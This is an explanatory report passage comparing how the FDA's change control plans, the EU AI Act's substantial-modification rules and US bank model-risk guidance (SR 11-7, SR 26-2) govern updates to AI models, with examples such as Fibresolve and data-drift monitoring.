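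The maker should also state in the plan what will trigger retraining and how often it expects to update the device, whether once a year or continuously. The FDA will consider plans for devices that update themselves without human review, though it suggests limiting how much they can change.

The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. Retraining on new data from the same kind of patients can qualify, as can accepting images from another model of scanner. The device's intended use has to stay the same. The guidance gives hypothetical examples:

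| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor that warns when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining to reduce false alarms without missing many more unstable patients | Claiming that the retrained model also predicts instability before it begins |
| Software that analyses photographs of skin | Use on more smartphones with good enough cameras | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients instead of doctors |
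| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different standard from the one in the plan |

If a maker departs from its plan, the FDA can seek to have the device seized or its sale stopped.

The maker of the intensive-care monitor compares each new version with the original device, which prevents small losses from adding up. If each version were instead compared with the one before and could miss 2 per cent more unstable patients, five updates could raise the total increase to 10 per cent without any of them failing its test. The comparison with the original limits that increase to 2 per cent.

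### One update made under a plan

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease, from chest scans. Its second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Some of the researchers work for the software's maker.

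The new version detected 37 of the 83 patients with the condition, and the old one detected 34. The new version also correctly cleared 191 of the other 217 patients, compared with 188 for the old one. The two versions disagreed about 10 patients, and the totals imply that the new one was right about eight of them. The difference may be a real improvement or chance.

Under the plan, the new version had to meet the original targets and be shown to be less than 10 percentage points worse than the old one. The old version detected 41 per cent of patients with the disease, so with enough test patients, a version that detected only 32 per cent could in principle have passed. The patients' records date from 2005 to 2018. Using the same records for both versions makes the comparison fair but can't show how well either works on today's patients. In its guidance, the FDA therefore asks makers how they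 will add newer data or replace old data with it.

### Few makers use plans

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a research letter by Dabek and colleagues, who found predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent. Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, and Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* found them for 30 of 295 devices cleared in 2025. Together they found 58 plans in two years, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three, so the studies must differ in their definitions or contain errors. In all three counts, the great majority of AI devices have no plan.

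Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers have not yet been identified. One may be the work of preparing a plan. Legal experts quoted in *Experts offer advice on preparing PCCPs* (Eglovitch, 2025) warned companies not to underestimate how long this takes.

Some makers may also gain little from a plan. Clearance took a median of 142 days for AI devices cleared in 2025, according to Innolitics. In the Hong Kong intensive-care data, nine years of ageing reduced a model's AUROC by less than 0.03. At that rate, a 142-day delay would lower it by about 0.001. A plan is worth more to the maker of a device whose performance declines quickly or that often has to work with new equipment.

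### Watching a device after release

In its guidance on plans, the FDA asks makers how they will monitor performance, including in patient subgroups, and whether they have criteria for a rollback. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, the FDA also issued draft guidance in 2025 that covers monitoring plans to detect data drift.

Under the older reporting system, makers report adverse events, such as an injury to a patient, which do not include a gradual loss of accuracy. The system is therefore poorly suited to detecting such a loss. Babic and colleagues reviewed 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and judged the system insufficient for assessing whether the devices were safe and effective, according to Afdideh and colleagues.

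One proposed software tool separately assesses a new version of a model and the version already in use. In one simulated case, corrupted data made both versions fail. A hospital in that position can't solve the problem by rejecting the update, and may have to stop using the model. In a test with real records from two hospitals, the tool's drift measure detected the switch from one hospital to the other every time when it had 500 or more patients to compare, with no false alarms. It was less reliable with small batches, and it can't detect concept drift because it examines only the inputs.

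### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess it against the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, and again after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, a change to a system that keeps learning in use is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation.

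If the benefits agency had built its own fraud model and planned to retrain it every 13 weeks within set limits on accuracy, it would not need a new assessment each time. It would need one if it began using the model to set the amount of each payment, because that would change the model's purpose. Adding shift records from the apps as an unplanned input would require a new assessment only if it affected compliance, which is harder to judge because the Act gives no figure for how much a system's behaviour can change before compliance is affected.

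Afdideh and colleagues also find the term ambiguous and say that no EU instrument yet offers an equivalent of the FDA's plan. A medical device maker must also satisfy the EU's separate medical device law, so planning a change under the AI Act may not be enough. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, note that the July 2026 amendments let the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equal protection.

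An organisation that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. With a rented model, the change may come from the developer instead. Khan and Saeed point out that the firm selling a medical system is still responsible for compliance, but may be unable to make the developer hand over the necessary documents. They recommend making provision of those documents a condition of the purchase.

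If a high-risk system continues to learn, Article 15 requires its provider to design it to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The provider must also take measures against any feedback loops that remain. The hospital model that learned from its predecessor's successful warnings not to issue warnings had this kind of problem, but it learned only when staff retrained it. Article 15 might not cover such a model if "continue to learn" means learning automatically. Article 10 partly fills this gap by requiring providers to examine their training data for bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs.

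Like the Act's oversight duties, these requirements don't apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 111 largely exempts systems already in use by then until their design changes significantly, so a provider can delay compliance by keeping an old model unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

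### Model checks inside banks

American bank regulators don't approve individual models in this way. Their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, told banks to have people independent of the developers validate models, to validate material changes, and to review each model at least once a year. Kurshan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that banks monitored many AI models little more often than once a year, so changes in the data could go unnoticed for months. Banks also often allowed only offline training, which ruled out models that learn from each new case.

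On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets and sets no fixed interval for validation. The timing depends partly on how often and how much a model changes. Banks should generally validate a model before first using it, but an urgent business need can justify using it sooner, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. A bank facing a new kind of fraud could therefore use a retrained model for small payments while its validators finish their work.

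The new guidance is also explicitly unenforceable. A bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, though regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* describes a change of emphasis from the old guidance, which was designed to reduce the risk of bad models, to the new guidance, which also accounts for the risk of not using models.

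SR 26-2 covers conventional machine learning, such as credit and fraud models, but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are changing so fast. Banks have to choose their own controls for those. In April the OCC, which regulates national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI and agents. SR 26-2 also excludes simple arithmetic, so a bank's version of Robodebt's income averaging would not count as a model.

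### Who reviews a change

| | FDA | EU AI Act | US bank guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a new review | A significant change outside the plan | A substantial modification | The bank's own policy, based on the model's risk and how it has changed |
| Who reviews it | The FDA; the maker tests planned changes itself | The provider itself for most listed uses; an outside body for high-risk medical devices | Validators inside the bank or hired by it |
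| How long it takes | A median of 142 days for AI devices cleared in 2025; for planned changes, as long as the maker's tests take | The Act sets no general time | No set time; often close to a year in 2020, according to Kurshan and colleagues |
| What part affected people have | None in the review of a particular change | None in the assessment | None |

The 142-day figure covers new devices as well as changes to old ones, so reviews of updates may be shorter or longer. The figure for banks is rougher and predates SR 26-2. Both figures suggest that reviews can delay updates by months, but they don't show how many of those updates would have helped anyone. Even the Fibresolve study doesn't estimate how much time the plan saved.

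There is even less evidence on whether the reviews prevent harm. A faulty update that a reviewer stops never produces an adverse event, and a locked model that slowly gets worse may not produce a reportable one, so counting adverse events misses both the main benefit of these rules and one of their main drawbacks. SR 26-2 is also limited because it defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. A bank that refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it loses a little interest, but the applicant may lose a house. Other laws protect borrowers, but a validator who followed only this definition could give the applicant's loss too little weight.

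Patients have had some influence on the FDA's general policy. An advisory committee on patient engagement discussed AI devices in October 2020, and anyone can comment on the guidance. The FDA recommends that a device's labelling describe the changes made under its plan and how users will hear about them, for example through a version history. That could help patients find out which version analysed their scan. Under the AI Act, people can seek an explanation or complain about a system, but they do so after it has affected them.

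None of the three sets of rules specifically requires an organisation to re-examine a model after a certain number of people have successfully challenged its outputs. A device maker could include such a trigger in its plan. The FDA already asks makers how they will track wrong diagnoses that don't qualify as adverse events, and these include diagnoses corrected after a patient challenges them.
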